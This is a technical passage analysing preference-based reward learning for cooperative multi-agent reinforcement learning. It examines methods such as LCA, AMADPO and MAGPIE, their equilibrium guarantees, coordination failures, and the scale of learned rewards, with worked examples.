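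This alone does not break the guarantee, because a potential may use any part of the state, including the teammate's position. But the ego's reward then reflects more than the ego's own action, even if every label judged only that action.

Giving zero reward to an agent that stood still removes some of this interference, since an idle agent can't gain or lose from its teammates' work, but the guarantee no longer holds. Suppose, for simplicity, that crossing between the switches takes one step. The ego starts at the left switch and the teammate at the right one.

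| Step | Ego | Teammate | Change in ego's score | Ego's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | waits | crosses to the left | −1.1 | 0 |
| 2 | crosses to the right | waits | +1.1 | +1.1 |
| 3 | waits | crosses to the right | −1.1 | 0 |
| 4 | crosses to the left | waits | +1.1 | +1.1 |

After four steps, every agent is back at the start. The changes in the ego's score add up to zero, but the ego has earned 2.2 and can earn it again by repeating the loop. An extra reward that agents can collect by going in circles can change which policies are best. The teammate loses 1.1 each time it crosses, so it would probably learn to stop, and the policies that reached the best return evidently escaped such loops. Still, the example shows that the extra reward is not guaranteed to leave the best policies unchanged.

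The rule for standing still also gives correct waiting the same zero as idling. In Victim-Rubble, the green agent sometimes ought to wait for the orange agent to clear a path. Lin and colleagues state that their rewards penalise the orange agent as soon as it stops moving towards the important rubble, but under their formula an agent that simply stops receives zero rather than a penalty.

An agent that acts can still be penalised when a teammate succeeds. Lin and colleagues plot the green agent's rewards, based on GPT-4o's rankings, over one Victim-Rubble episode. The agent received positive rewards for healing victims and turning towards the right target, but negative rewards at two steps where its teammate made important progress and it did "nothing special" itself. It presumably moved or turned at those steps, since standing still would have earned zero. Lin and colleagues suggest that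 the language model tends to push the green agent to make progress, which helps to prevent laziness. The scores may instead have fallen only because of the teammate's move, and one episode is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

LCA also leaves out the discount factor. It gives a reward of $\sigma(o') - \sigma(o)$, but the guarantee requires $\gamma\sigma(o') - \sigma(o)$ with the same $\gamma$ that the learning algorithm uses. *SAT-MARL* made the same simplification, using a discount factor of 1 in the shaping term and mostly 0.95 in learning, and found the effect negligible in its experiments.

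The difference matters more if the agents have no other reward. The single-agent version trained without the environment's reward, and Lin and colleagues do not say whether LCA adds the team reward during training. Exact potential-based shaping would be useless alone, because every policy would earn $-\Phi(s_0)$ and there would be nothing to learn. With LCA's version, and leaving aside the rule for standing still, an agent's discounted total is

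$$\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \big[\sigma(o_{t+1}) - \sigma(o_t)\big] = -\sigma(o_0) + (1 - \gamma) \sum_{t \ge 1} \gamma^{t-1} \sigma(o_t),$$

where the score keeps its last value after the episode ends. The agent therefore maximises a weighted average of its future scores and does best by reaching high-scoring states early. This is a reasonable objective if the scores are right, but the agents then depend on them completely. A consistent error in real potential-based shaping can only delay learning or lead to a different equilibrium of the original game. In a reward that stands alone, the same error changes the goal.

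If $\gamma$ is close to 1, an agent also loses little return by taking a long time to reach a high score. In the 2024 experiments, Lin and colleagues subtracted a constant from the reward at every step in all tasks but one, and called such a penalty essential to stop agents from exploiting the reward. The size of the constant mattered less when the reward was the change in score than when it was the score itself.

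*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* describes a class of games in which agents that each follow their own policy gradient converge to a Nash equilibrium. A game belongs to this class if all agents share one reward, or if each agent's reward is a shared part plus a part that depends only on the state and that agent's own action. LCA falls outside these cases because its individual reward depends on the next state, which the teammates help to determine. Its agents may still converge, as they did in most of the experiments, but this result does not guarantee it.

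The method fits its scores before training, using randomly sampled pairs of consecutive states. Lin acknowledges that most simulators allow this sampling but the real world does not, and proposes alternating between training the agents and collecting new pairs, which would change the scores while the agents learn. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the guarantee about Nash equilibria also holds for potentials that change over time, including ones revised from human feedback. It also warns that the learning algorithm must adapt to a changing reward, and that the theory does not determine whether learning becomes faster or slower.

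## How can an agent that did well in a losing trajectory still be learned from?

Kou and colleagues train a team on pairs of recorded segments. Each pair has one label for the whole team and one for each agent. In their method, Agent-aware Multi-Agent Direct Preference Optimization (AMADPO), the team label determines which segment the policies move towards, and each agent's label determines how strongly its own policy moves. An agent that played well in the losing segment therefore loses less of its good behaviour. The similarly named MADPO is a different method, for teams of language models.

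### Why recordings mix good and bad agents

When a team trains live, its recent experience comes from policies with about the same amount of training. Recordings can come from anyone, so a single team score may cover both a skilled operator and a beginner.

In *Learning from Good Trajectories in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Tian, Kuang and colleagues (2022) tested ICQ on StarCraft recordings in which two units acted at random and a third followed a moderately trained policy. The resulting team did worse than a team of three moderately trained units, probably because two of its members had learned to imitate random play. Randomly swapping observations and actions between units didn't help, because the share of good recordings stayed the same.

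Their method, Shared Individual Trajectories (SIT), estimates each agent's share of the true team reward and samples recordings with a high individual return more often. Agents of the same type share a pool of recordings, so an agent with only bad recordings can learn from a teammate's good ones. On a low-quality dataset for the same map, SIT averaged a return of 11.1, compared with 5.2 for ICQ and 2.9 for the recorded behaviour.

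SIT needs the true team reward, which preference data don't include. *MisoDICE* (2025) works without reward labels. It uses a language model and preference learning to pick expert-quality trajectories out of a mixed collection, and the team then imitates them. AMADPO is designed to separate the agents within a trajectory.

### Moving policies without a reward model

AMADPO builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), a technique from language-model training that skips the separate reward model. As *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) sets it out, DPO gives response $y$ to prompt $x$ the implicit reward

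$$\hat r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference model and $\beta$ sets the scale. The reward is positive if $\pi$ makes the response more likely than the reference does. DPO puts this quantity into the Bradley–Terry formula, so fitting the judge's choices changes the policy directly.

The derivation leaves out an unknown term that depends only on the prompt, which cancels because both responses answer the same prompt. Two segments of a game usually pass through different states, so this cancellation fails. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning* (CPL), solve the problem for single agents by assuming that people judge how close each action was to the best one available, instead of adding up rewards. If neither of two segments reaches the goal, for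 instance, both may earn zero reward, but a person will still prefer the one that moved towards it. When the agent also earns a bonus of strength $\alpha$ for keeping its choices random, the optimal policy $\pi^*$ and its advantage $A^*$ satisfy

$$A^*(s, a) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s),$$

so log-probabilities can replace rewards in the Bradley–Terry formula.

CPL recovers the optimal policy when it has unlimited preferences from such a judge. Hejna and colleagues warn that with limited data, many policies fit equally well, including some that favour actions absent from the recordings. Applying CPL to a team whose agents choose independently also implicitly assumes that the optimal team advantage is a sum of individual contributions. This is because the logarithm of the joint policy is then a sum with one term per agent.

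For their own single-agent method, DPPO, An, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, describe training as bringing the policy closer to the preferred segment than to the other one. Kou and colleagues adopt this description for each agent. The distance between policy $\pi_i$ and agent $i$'s part of a segment, $\sigma_i$, is the average over its $T$ steps,

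$$d(\pi_i, \sigma_i) = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t} d_{oa}(\pi_i, o_{t,i}, a_{t,i}),$$

and they try two measures for a single step:

$$d_{\text{action}} = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_i(\cdot \mid o_{t,i})}\big[\lVert a_{t,i} - a \rVert_2\big], \qquad d_{\text{policy}} = -\alpha \log \frac{\pi_i(a_{t,i} \mid o_{t,i})}{\mu_i(a_{t,i} \mid o_{t,i})}.$$

The first measures how far the agent's actions would be from the recorded one. The second is DPO's implicit reward with the sign reversed. Its reference $\mu_i$ is an estimate, obtained in AMADPO by behaviour cloning, of the policy that produced the recordings.

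Distances between actions make sense for a robot joint, where a slightly wrong movement is almost right, but StarCraft actions are separate options. If each action is encoded as a one-hot vector, any two different actions are $\sqrt{2}$ apart and $d_{\text{action}}$ equals $\sqrt{2}\,(1 - \pi_i(a_{t,i} \mid o_{t,i}))$. Raising an action's probability from 1% to 1.1% reduces $d_{\text{action}}$ by only 0.0014, but reduces $d_{\text{policy}}$ by about $0.095\alpha$. Using $d_{\text{action}}$ therefore gives the agent little incentive to make unlikely good actions more likely.

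With $\sigma^+$ for the winning segment and $\sigma^-$ for the losing one, the policy loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{policy}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{e^{-d(\pi, \sigma^+)}}{e^{-d(\pi, \sigma^+)} + \lambda_p\, e^{-d(\pi, \sigma^-)}}\right].$$

In the simplest version, the team distance $d(\pi, \sigma)$ is the average of the agents' distances. Kou and colleagues' loss for one pair is $\log\big(1 + \lambda_p e^{d(\pi,\sigma^+) - d(\pi,\sigma^-)}\big)$, where $\lambda_p$ is between 0 and 1. This loss depends only on the difference between the distances, so the policy can move away from both segments equally without penalty. They include $\lambda_p$ to penalise policies that drift away from the winning segment, but a smaller $\lambda_p$ just weakens the update. An and colleagues put the constant inside the exponent, as $e^{-\lambda d(\pi, \sigma^-)}$, which does penalise this drift.

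### From agent labels to weights

Before training the policies, AMADPO fits a preference predictor. It gives each agent's part of a segment a score $\rho(\sigma_i)$, and uses these scores to predict both the team label $y$ and the agent labels $y_i$. A label is 0 if segment $\sigma^0$ was better, 1 if $\sigma^1$ was better and 0.5 for a tie. With $P_{MA}$ and $P_A$ as the Bradley–Terry probabilities for the team and for one agent, the losses are

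$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{global}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[(1-y)\log P_{MA}(\sigma^0 \succ \sigma^1) + y \log P_{MA}(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0)\big],$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{local}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i (1-y_i)\log P_A(\sigma_i^0 \succ \sigma_i^1) + y_i \log P_A(\sigma_i^1 \succ \sigma_i^0)\Big],$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{global}} + \lambda_l\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{local}},$$

where $\lambda_l$, between 0 and 1, sets the influence of the agent labels.

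The predictor then ranks new, unlabelled pairs for the team, which saves labels. It also supplies a weight for each agent:

$$\omega_i^+ = \frac{e^{\rho(\sigma_i^+)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\rho(\sigma_j^+)/\tau}}, \qquad \omega_i^- = \frac{e^{-\rho(\sigma_i^-)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-\rho(\sigma_j^-)/\tau}}.$$

AMADPO replaces the average distance in the policy loss with the weighted sum $\sum_i \omega_i\, d(\pi_i, \sigma_i)$. In the winning segment, the agents with the highest scores get the largest weights. In the losing segment, the minus sign reverses this order, so the loss mainly pushes the policies of the agents that did badly away from that segment. A lower temperature $\tau$ makes the weights more unequal.

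Each agent label compares an agent with itself in another segment, while the weights compare it with its teammates. Preferences don't fix a zero point for the scores, so if the predictor averages over agents, adding 5 to all of agent A's scores changes no predicted label. However, it pushes A's weight towards 1 in winning segments and towards 0 in losing ones. A scoring network shared by all agents limits this for identical units, because it gives the same observation and action the same score whichever agent they belong to. But the labels don't put the scores of different types of unit on a common scale.

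Kou and colleagues checked the weights on two of the hardest StarCraft maps, both with several types of unit. A simple network and a recurrent network (LSTM) gave above-average weight to many agents that performed poorly, even though both were trained on agent labels. The Preference Transformer gave reasonable weights, and MAPT, which uses attention across agents, gave better ones, so the predictor's structure mattered as well as the labels.

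### One pair with three agents

Suppose agents 1 and 2 did better in the winning segment and agent 3 did better in the losing one. The predictor gives each agent a score of 1 for its better performance and 0 for its worse one. Let $\tau = \lambda_p = 1$, and let the policies start equally far from both segments. The table shows the strength of the first update, with a plus for a move towards the recorded actions and a minus for a move away.

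| Training rule | Agents 1 and 2, winning segment | Agents 1 and 2, losing segment | Agent 3, winning segment | Agent 3, losing segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team label, equal weights | +0.17 | −0.17 | +0.17 | −0.17 |
| AMADPO without the reversal | +0.21 | −0.11 | +0.08 | −0.29 |
| AMADPO | +0.21 | −0.21 | +0.08 | −0.08 |
| Separate DPO loss for each agent | +0.17 | −0.17 | −0.17 | +0.17 |

Under the team label alone, agent 3 moves towards its worse performance and away from its better one. AMADPO roughly halves both errors but does not correct either. Because its weights are always positive, it never moves any agent towards the losing segment, although Kou and colleagues describe the method as learning from good agents in both segments. Lowering $\tau$ can only bring agent 3's update closer to zero.

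Agent 3 can still learn its good behaviour from other pairs. Suppose it performs well as often in losing segments like this one as in winning segments where one teammate also did well. With equal weights, the updates of +0.17 and −0.17 cancel. With AMADPO, they are +0.21 and −0.08, so the net update favours the good behaviour. If the agent plays well only in losing segments, AMADPO slows the loss of that behaviour but can't reinforce it.

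In the last row of the table, each agent's own label determines the direction, so agent 3 directly imitates its better performance in the losing segment. The data already contain the labels needed for this, but Kou and colleagues did not test it.

### What happened in StarCraft

The experiments cover 12 StarCraft maps. Kou and colleagues trained teams online, saved their policies at intervals and sorted them into poor, medium and good. They then gave different units policies of different quality and recorded the games, much as Tian and colleagues did. Low-quality datasets combine medium and poor policies, and medium-quality datasets combine good and poor ones. Each of the 24 datasets has 500 labelled pairs and 3,000 unlabelled ones. Scripts derived the team labels from the true reward and the agent labels from the quality of each unit's policy.

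The baselines include ICQ with the true rewards, ICQ with four learned reward models that also had the agent labels, and team versions of CPL and DPPO. Each method had five runs with different random seeds. Kou and colleagues report average returns but not the share of battles the teams won. The table averages the published returns over all 24 datasets.

| Method | Average return |
|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.3 |
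| ICQ with learned rewards, best of four models | 5.5 |
| DPPO, team version | 6.1 |
| CPL, team version | 7.1 |
| ICQ with true rewards | 8.9 |
| AMADPO | 9.6 |

AMADPO had the highest return on 15 datasets and beat ICQ trained with true rewards on 19. ICQ learned from a team reward, whereas AMADPO also had labels that revealed which units had the better policies, so this result does not mean that preferences are more informative than rewards.

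Of the nine datasets where AMADPO did not lead, ICQ with true rewards led on four, ICQ with MAPT's rewards on three and CPL on two. The largest gap was on the medium-quality dataset for 1c3s5z, a map with three types of unit, where ICQ with true rewards scored 17.7 and AMADPO 12.6. AMADPO also lost to CPL on the low-quality dataset for that map. These two losses might arise because different units have scores on different scales, although AMADPO led on both datasets for MMM2, which also has three types of unit.

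It is harder to say how much the agent weights contributed, because Kou and colleagues did not test AMADPO with equal weights. CPL is the closest baseline to that version, but they attribute AMADPO's lead over CPL to both the preference predictor and the weights. The reversal test described earlier shows only that the correct weight direction in the losing segment works better than the reverse.

Raising the temperature makes the weights more equal, so the temperature test is a partial substitute. Going from $\tau = 0.5$ to $\tau = 2$ lowered the return in three of four comparisons, from 10.16 to 9.16 on the medium-quality dataset for 8m_vs_9m and by smaller amounts on both MMM2 datasets. On the low-quality dataset for 8m_vs_9m, it raised the return from 5.44 to 8.58. The more equal weights did much better there, although Kou and colleagues call the method robust to temperature within a narrow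 range.

They also call the method insensitive to $\lambda_p$. Raising $\lambda_p$ from 0.1 to 1 changed the average return by about half a point on the MMM2 datasets but lowered it by around 1.5 points on the 8m_vs_9m datasets.

In the comparison of distances, $d_{\text{policy}}$ did better than $d_{\text{action}}$ on three of four datasets. On the fourth, the low-quality MMM2 dataset, it scored 3.56 against 7.01, although AMADPO with $d_{\text{policy}}$ scores 6.58 on that dataset in the main results. The same $d_{\text{action}}$ figures also appear in the reversal test, so this comparison doesn't establish which distance is better. The main results for behaviour cloning are also suspicious, because the averages and standard deviations are identical on 5m_vs_6m and 8m_vs_9m for both dataset qualities. AMADPO's overall lead is large enough that a few such errors wouldn't erase it, but small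 differences on single maps are unreliable.

### When good behaviour depended on the teammates

Copying an agent's good behaviour is safe if it would be good with any teammate, but can fail if it was good only in combination with what a teammate did. *AlberDICE* (Matsunaga, Lee et al., 2023) shows this with a game like the two-door example, in which two agents earn 1 only if one chooses A and the other chooses B. Suppose the recordings contain only the two successful outcomes, (A, B) and (B, A), in equal numbers. Each agent chose A half the time, and every choice was right. But if each agent copies its own choices independently, both will choose the same option half the time, and the team will fail.

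Adding a bad example can make the learned policy worse. Suppose the recordings also contain (A, A), and a perfect judge compares it with each of the good outcomes. Between (A, B) and (A, A), agent 1 chose A both times and agent 2 did better with B. Between (B, A) and (A, A), agent 1 did better with B. These labels are all correct, but a policy loss with equal weights teaches both agents to choose B, and (B, B) earns 0 and never appears in the recordings. AMADPO's weights also push the agents towards B, because if an agent chose A in both pairs, the weights encourage A less in the winning pair than they discourage it in the losing pair. A separate DPO loss for each agent also teaches both to choose B.

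Whether teammates' recorded actions mislead an agent depends on how the agents' actions combine. *Coordination Failure in Cooperative Offline MARL* (Tilbury, Formanek and colleagues, 2024) studies algorithms that improve each agent's action against its teammates' recorded actions. If the reward is the sum of two agents' actions, $a_x + a_y$, no dataset can mislead them. If it is the product $a_x a_y$, the agents should choose numbers with the same sign. But from a recording with a positive $a_x$ and a negative $a_y$, agent $x$ learns to go negative and agent $y$ positive, so they can swap signs and still disagree. In one test, the recorded actions were spread evenly between −1 and 1, with averages of −0.02 and 0.04. That slight imbalance sent the team towards low rewards from all three starting points.

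Better judgements of joint actions don't solve this by themselves. *A Model-Based Solution to the Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Coordination Problem* (2023) describes a game where two agents must both go left or both go right. A central critic easily learns the value of every combination from fixed data, but the separate agents still have no consistent way to pick the same direction. In *CODA*, Hedman, Tessera and colleagues (2026) add that covering every relevant joint action is not enough either, because the recorded teammates don't change as the current ones learn. AMADPO has no critic, but its agent labels are also tied to recorded teammates.

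The StarCraft experiments only partly test this danger. Each good policy learned alongside teammates from its own training run, but was then recorded playing with policies of a different quality. The high returns suggest that much of what makes a unit good in these battles carries over to other teammates. They are weak evidence about tasks where success depends on following a shared convention.

The offline methods that address the problem train each agent on data that matches how its teammates currently behave. Matsunaga and colleagues train one agent at a time and favour recorded steps in which the others acted as their current policies would. Once agent 2 tends to choose B, agent 1 trains mostly on (A, B) and learns to choose A. Hedman and colleagues instead train a generative model on the recordings to produce new trajectories that resemble the current team's behaviour.

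Both methods use recorded rewards. With preference data, the first method could multiply an agent's weight by the probability that its current teammates would repeat their recorded actions, so a good move would count only while teammates still followed the plan behind it. The second would need a judge or the preference predictor to rank the generated trajectories, including those with situations no judge had labelled.

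## How are separate judgements combined into one team objective?

After learning a separate reward for each agent, the algorithm can either train each agent on its own reward, as in LCA, or add the rewards together and train every agent on the sum. The choice matters most when an action raises one agent's reward and lowers another's.

Suppose the first stage of a production line starts to run faster. Its learned reward rises by 1.0, but parts pile up at the second stage, whose learned reward falls by 1.5. If the first stage trains only on its own reward, it learns to run faster, because that reward doesn't reflect the pile-up. Training it on the sum of the two rewards, which falls by 0.5, teaches it not to speed up.

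Summing the rewards also loses the distinction between agents. If one agent earns +1 and a teammate earns −1 in the same step, both receive zero, just as they would under a single team reward. The separate reward models show which agent did well, but the agents train on the total, so the learning algorithm has to work out each agent's contribution again.

### One judge and one reward model per agent

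Mu and colleagues developed the most complete version of the summing approach, Multi-AGent Preference-Integrated lEarning (MAGPIE). Each agent has its own judge, and training repeats these steps:

1. The team acts, and the algorithm stores the transitions in a replay buffer, a memory of past play.
2. At regular intervals, the algorithm draws 300 pairs of segments for each agent and asks that agent's judge which segment is better.
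3. It fits agent $i$'s reward model $\hat r^i(s, \mathbf{a})$ to that judge's answers with the Bradley–Terry loss.
4. It adds the models to get the team reward, $\hat r(s, \mathbf{a}) = \sum_i \hat r^i(s, \mathbf{a})$, and recalculates the rewards of all stored transitions.
5. It trains the policies on $\hat r$ with QMIX.

In QMIX, raising one agent's value never lowers the team's. *Agent Q-Mix* (2026) proves that, under this condition, the agents' separate choices also maximise the estimated team value. MAGPIE applies the same condition to rewards. If one agent's reward rises and the others stay the same, the sum rises. Mu and colleagues call this property monotonic aggregation.

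The reward models also receive a penalty when a segment that one judge prefers has a lower estimated team total than the alternative. Let $\sigma^+$ be the segment that agent $i$'s judge preferred, $\sigma^-$ the other one, and $\hat R$ the discounted sum of all the agents' learned rewards over a segment. The loss for agent $i$'s model is

$$\mathcal{L}^i = \mathcal{L}^i_{\text{pref}} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[\max\big(0,\ \hat R(\sigma^-) - \hat R(\sigma^+)\big)\big],$$

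with $\lambda = 0.02$ in the experiments.

When the judges disagree, this penalty has the awkward effect of pulling the two segments' totals together. If A's judge prefers the first segment and B's judge prefers the second, one of the two penalties applies whichever segment has the higher total, and only a tie avoids both. With $\lambda = 0.02$ the pull is weak, because the Bradley–Terry loss pushes harder in favour of a judge's choice until the model gives that choice a probability of about 98%.

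### What the equilibrium proof assumes

Mu and colleagues prove from seven premises that any joint policy that maximises the summed reward is a Nash equilibrium for the team's true reward. This means that no agent can improve the team's result by changing only its own policy.

| Premise | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Consistent preferences | For each agent, any two segments of equal length have a ranking, and the rankings never contradict each other |
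| Available judges | Each agent has a judge who can supply these rankings |
| Bounded team reward | The team has a true reward, and its size has a limit |
| Approval | If one agent changes its policy and the others do not, its judge approves exactly when the team's expected return rises |
| Local rewards | Each judge's rankings follow the discounted sum of a local reward $r^i(s, \mathbf{a})$ |
| Link to the team reward | The true team reward is a smooth function $F$ of the local rewards |
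| Limited harm | When a judge approves such a change, the teammates' local returns together fall by less than the agent's own return rises |

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a joint policy maximises the sum, but one agent could still raise the team's true return by changing its own policy. By the approval premise, its judge prefers the change, so the agent's local return rises. By the limited-harm premise, its teammates lose less than it gains, so the sum rises too. But the sum was at its maximum, so no such change exists.

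A companion theorem covers a procedure that uses the judges directly, without reward models. The procedure tries one alternative policy for one agent at a time and adopts it if that agent's judge approves. Every adopted change raises the team's return, so the procedure never returns to an earlier joint policy. If the agents have finitely many policies, it eventually stops at a Nash equilibrium. Mu and colleagues present the procedure as a concept, not a practical method, because it needs a judgement for every candidate policy and segments of unlimited length.

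Segment length matters because a judge who sees a short segment misses what happens later. The paper gives a sufficient length for segments whose returns differ by at least $\delta$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, rewards between −1 and 1 and $\delta = 1$, this length is about 530 steps. The longest segments in the experiments had 20 steps. Mu and colleagues note that their theorem about the summed reward sets no minimum length. However, the theorem still relies on the approval premise, which a judge who can't see the later consequences may not satisfy. A better policy will also sometimes produce a worse segment by chance.

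Monotonic aggregation does not remove the need for these premises. According to a lemma in the paper, if $F$ rises with each local reward, any segment that one agent's judge prefers brings a higher team return. The proof leaves out the case where one agent's action lowers its teammates' rewards. On the production line, the sum rises with each of the two rewards, but +1.0 for one agent and −1.5 for the other add up to −0.5. The lemma also assumes the approval premise, which it is meant to support. The main theorem doesn't depend on the lemma, since it assumes approval and limited harm directly.

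### What is left of the conflict

The approval premise rules out much of the conflict before training starts. On the production line, the first stage's judge must not approve of the higher speed if it harms the team more than it helps. To answer correctly, the judge has to estimate the effect on the whole team, a difficult task that separate judges were supposed to make unnecessary.

If the team's true reward is the sum of the local rewards, any change that raises the team's return also raises that sum, so approval implies limited harm. Limited harm is a separate requirement only when the team reward combines the local rewards in some other way.

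Training each agent on its own reward doesn't need the limited-harm premise. If the judges satisfy the approval premise and the learned rewards are right, an agent that can't raise its own return can't raise the team's either, so an equilibrium under separate rewards is also an equilibrium for the team. Summing the agents' rewards is more useful when the approval premise fails, because the sum can make an agent account for harm that its own judge overlooked.

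Even if both premises hold, judges can still disagree. The premises cover changes by one agent at a time, but several agents usually behave differently between two segments of recorded play, so one judge may prefer the first segment and another the second. In the sum, the sizes of the learned differences determine which segment ranks higher, whether or not those sizes are comparable.

### An equilibrium can be a poor result

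As with potential-based shaping, the guarantee of a Nash equilibrium doesn't prevent a poor result. This can happen even with perfect judges, as in the following game, which is not from the paper. Two agents each choose A or B. The team earns 10 if both choose A, 2 if both choose B and 0 if they choose differently.

When both agents choose B, a switch to A by either one alone would lower the reward from 2 to 0, so each agent's judge correctly rates that switch as bad. Both choosing B is therefore a Nash equilibrium.

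The procedure that changes one agent at a time can stop at a reward of 2 when 10 is possible. Suppose agent 1 starts with A and agent 2 with B, which earns 0. If agent 1 considers a change first, it switches to B and the reward rises to 2. Neither agent can then improve the reward alone, so the procedure stops. If agent 2 goes first, it switches to A and the team earns 10. Perfect judges approve either change because both raise the reward, so the result depends on which agent goes first.

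The summed reward does better here if each local reward equals the team's reward. The sum is then 20 when both agents choose A, 4 when both choose B and 0 otherwise, so a policy that maximises the sum chooses A for both agents. Training may not find that maximum. If a teammate chooses A with probability $p$, an agent's average reward is $10p$ for choosing A and $2(1-p)$ for choosing B. When $p$ is below one in six, B gives the higher average reward, and an agent that learns from its teammate's current behaviour will move towards B.

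Mu and colleagues prove that a simplified, purely additive form of QMIX converges to the best values for the learned reward. The proof requires, among other conditions, that these values be exactly a sum of one term per agent. The game doesn't meet this condition, for the same reason as the two-door example. The matching outcomes total 12 and the mismatched ones total 0.

### Adding rewards on different scales

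Suppose the higher speed raises the first stage's reward by 1.0 and lowers the second stage's by only 0.6. The sum is +0.4, so the team should speed up. If the second stage's model has learned its reward at twice the scale, the loss becomes 1.2 and the sum becomes −0.2, so the team learns to slow down. This can happen with exactly the same answers from the second judge, because doubling all the scores doesn't change any ranking.

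Doubling the scale also breaks the limited-harm premise, since a loss of 1.2 exceeds the gain of 1.0. Separate training would not have this problem, because doubling an agent's own reward doesn't change which policy earns the most of it.

The scale can also determine which equilibrium maximises the sum. In the next table, the two agents' true shares add up to the team's reward in the A-or-B game, but the second agent's model has learned its share at ten times the true scale.

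| Outcome | Team reward | Agent 1's share | Agent 2's share | Learned sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose A | 10 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 14.5 |
| Both choose B | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 15.5 |
| Different choices | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All seven premises hold for these learned rewards, and moving from a mismatch to a match raises both agents' rewards as well as the team's. Yet the learned sum is highest when both agents choose B, which earns the team 2 instead of 10. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees an equilibrium but not the best one. Agent 1's judge prefers both choosing A and agent 2's judge prefers both choosing B, but the sum is higher for B because agent 2's rewards are on an inflated scale. Reversing the choice takes a scale error of more than a factor of nine in this game, compared with 1.67 on the production line.

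### Do the proofs assume a common scale?

The proofs assume a common scale that is not among the seven premises. The theorem about the summed reward requires only that the learned rewards reproduce the judges' rankings, but its proof treats the learned totals as equal to the true local returns, which correct rankings alone can't ensure.

A further theorem concerns learning from unlimited comparisons that cover all the relevant situations. It states that each learned reward approaches $\alpha r^i + \beta$, where $\alpha$ is positive and $\beta$ is a constant. Since the theorem applies to one agent at a time, each agent could have a different $\alpha$. But the next theorem, for limited data, uses the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for everybody. It shows that in an equilibrium for the learned sum, no agent could raise the true sum of local rewards, measured on the learned scale, by more than

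$$\epsilon = \frac{2n\,\epsilon_r}{1 - \gamma},$$

where $n$ is the number of agents and $\epsilon_r$ is the largest error in any agent's reward at a single step. With three agents, $\gamma = 0.99$ and an error of 0.01, the limit is 6. If each agent can earn at most 1 per step, the largest possible return is 300, so the limit is 2% of that.

Mu and colleagues derive a bound on the squared error that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$ with $N$ labels. The error itself, $\epsilon_r$, would then shrink in proportion to $N^{-1/4}$, so halving it would take sixteen times as many labels. They instead state that $\epsilon_r$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, which would require only four times as many. Their bound also covers the average error over the data, while the equilibrium result needs a limit on the error in every situation. More data still plausibly helps, provided that the scales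 match.

### What sets the scale of a learned reward?

The labels can reveal a reward's scale if the judge sometimes makes mistakes. A judge who follows the Bradley–Terry model makes fewer mistakes when the difference in reward between two segments is larger, so the error rate shows how large the difference is. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that unlimited comparisons of this kind determine the rewards of all possible transitions, including their scale. MAGPIE compares only segments of equal length, so its comparisons can't determine a constant added to every reward, but they can still determine the scale.

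However, each judge's scale also depends on how consistent that judge is. Suppose two agents each have a better and a worse segment, and the two differences are equally important to the team. The first agent's judge picks the better segment 73% of the time, and the second agent's judge, who is more careful, does so 88% of the time. The first agent's reward model learns a difference of 1 and the second's learns a difference of 2. Adding the models gives the second agent twice the weight because its judge was more careful.

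Adding rewards across agents requires knowing their sizes, which even judges who never make mistakes cannot provide. Their answers give only the order of the segments, and Skalse and colleagues show that this order stays the same if all rewards are multiplied by any positive number. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) describes the same limit for a single agent. In its example, a gamble has equal chances of winning some amount and losing 10. A win of 1 and a win of 100 produce the same ranking of outcomes, but the gamble loses 4.5 on average in the first case and gains 45 in the second.

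As with unanimous answers in LCA, perfectly consistent labels let the scores move apart without limit. For a fixed list of items, *ResponseRank* (2025) gives the standard condition for a definite solution, up to an added constant, which is that a chain of wins must lead from every item to every other. If a judge never contradicts its own ranking, no chain leads from a lower item to a higher one, so the condition fails. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes a related failure in reward models for language models, where predicted probabilities drift towards 1, and adds a regularisation term to limit the score differences. A similar term could stop the drift in a team's reward models, but its settings would help determine the scale of the scores.

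The theory behind MAGPIE puts an upper limit on the size of each learned reward. With error-free labels, the best fit pushes each reward up to that limit, so an agent with a minor job could have as large a reward as an agent with a vital one. In practice, the size of the rewards would also depend on the network, the learning rate and the length of training.

The judges in Mu and colleagues' experiments were scripted rules that always chose the segment with the higher score, so their labels did not fix the scale of each agent's model. This probably mattered little when the agents were identical and had the same rule, because their models would tend to have similar scales. It matters more when the agents have different jobs. Mu and colleagues did not test the effect of rescaling one model.

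*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that when people have different preferences, Bradley–Terry reward learning can act as a hidden social welfare function, a rule for weighing their interests against each other. The sum in MAGPIE also hides a rule for weighing the agents' jobs. Giving all the reward models the same spread would at least make that rule explicit, but equal weights may not be the right ones. A few team rankings of pairs in which one agent gains and another loses would provide evidence about the right weights. On the production line, suppose the second model has twice its proper scale. If a reliable judge of the whole team prefers the higher speed, that model's weight in the sum has to be below 0.83.

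### Alternatives to a plain sum

Even when rewards are correctly scaled, their sum can hide a serious failure. If four agents each earn +0.5 and a fifth earns −1.9, the total is positive. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) raises this problem for language models trained with several rewards, such as one for each desired quality. It also argues against a sum because it gives equal weight to improving a reward that is already satisfactory and improving one that is unacceptably low.

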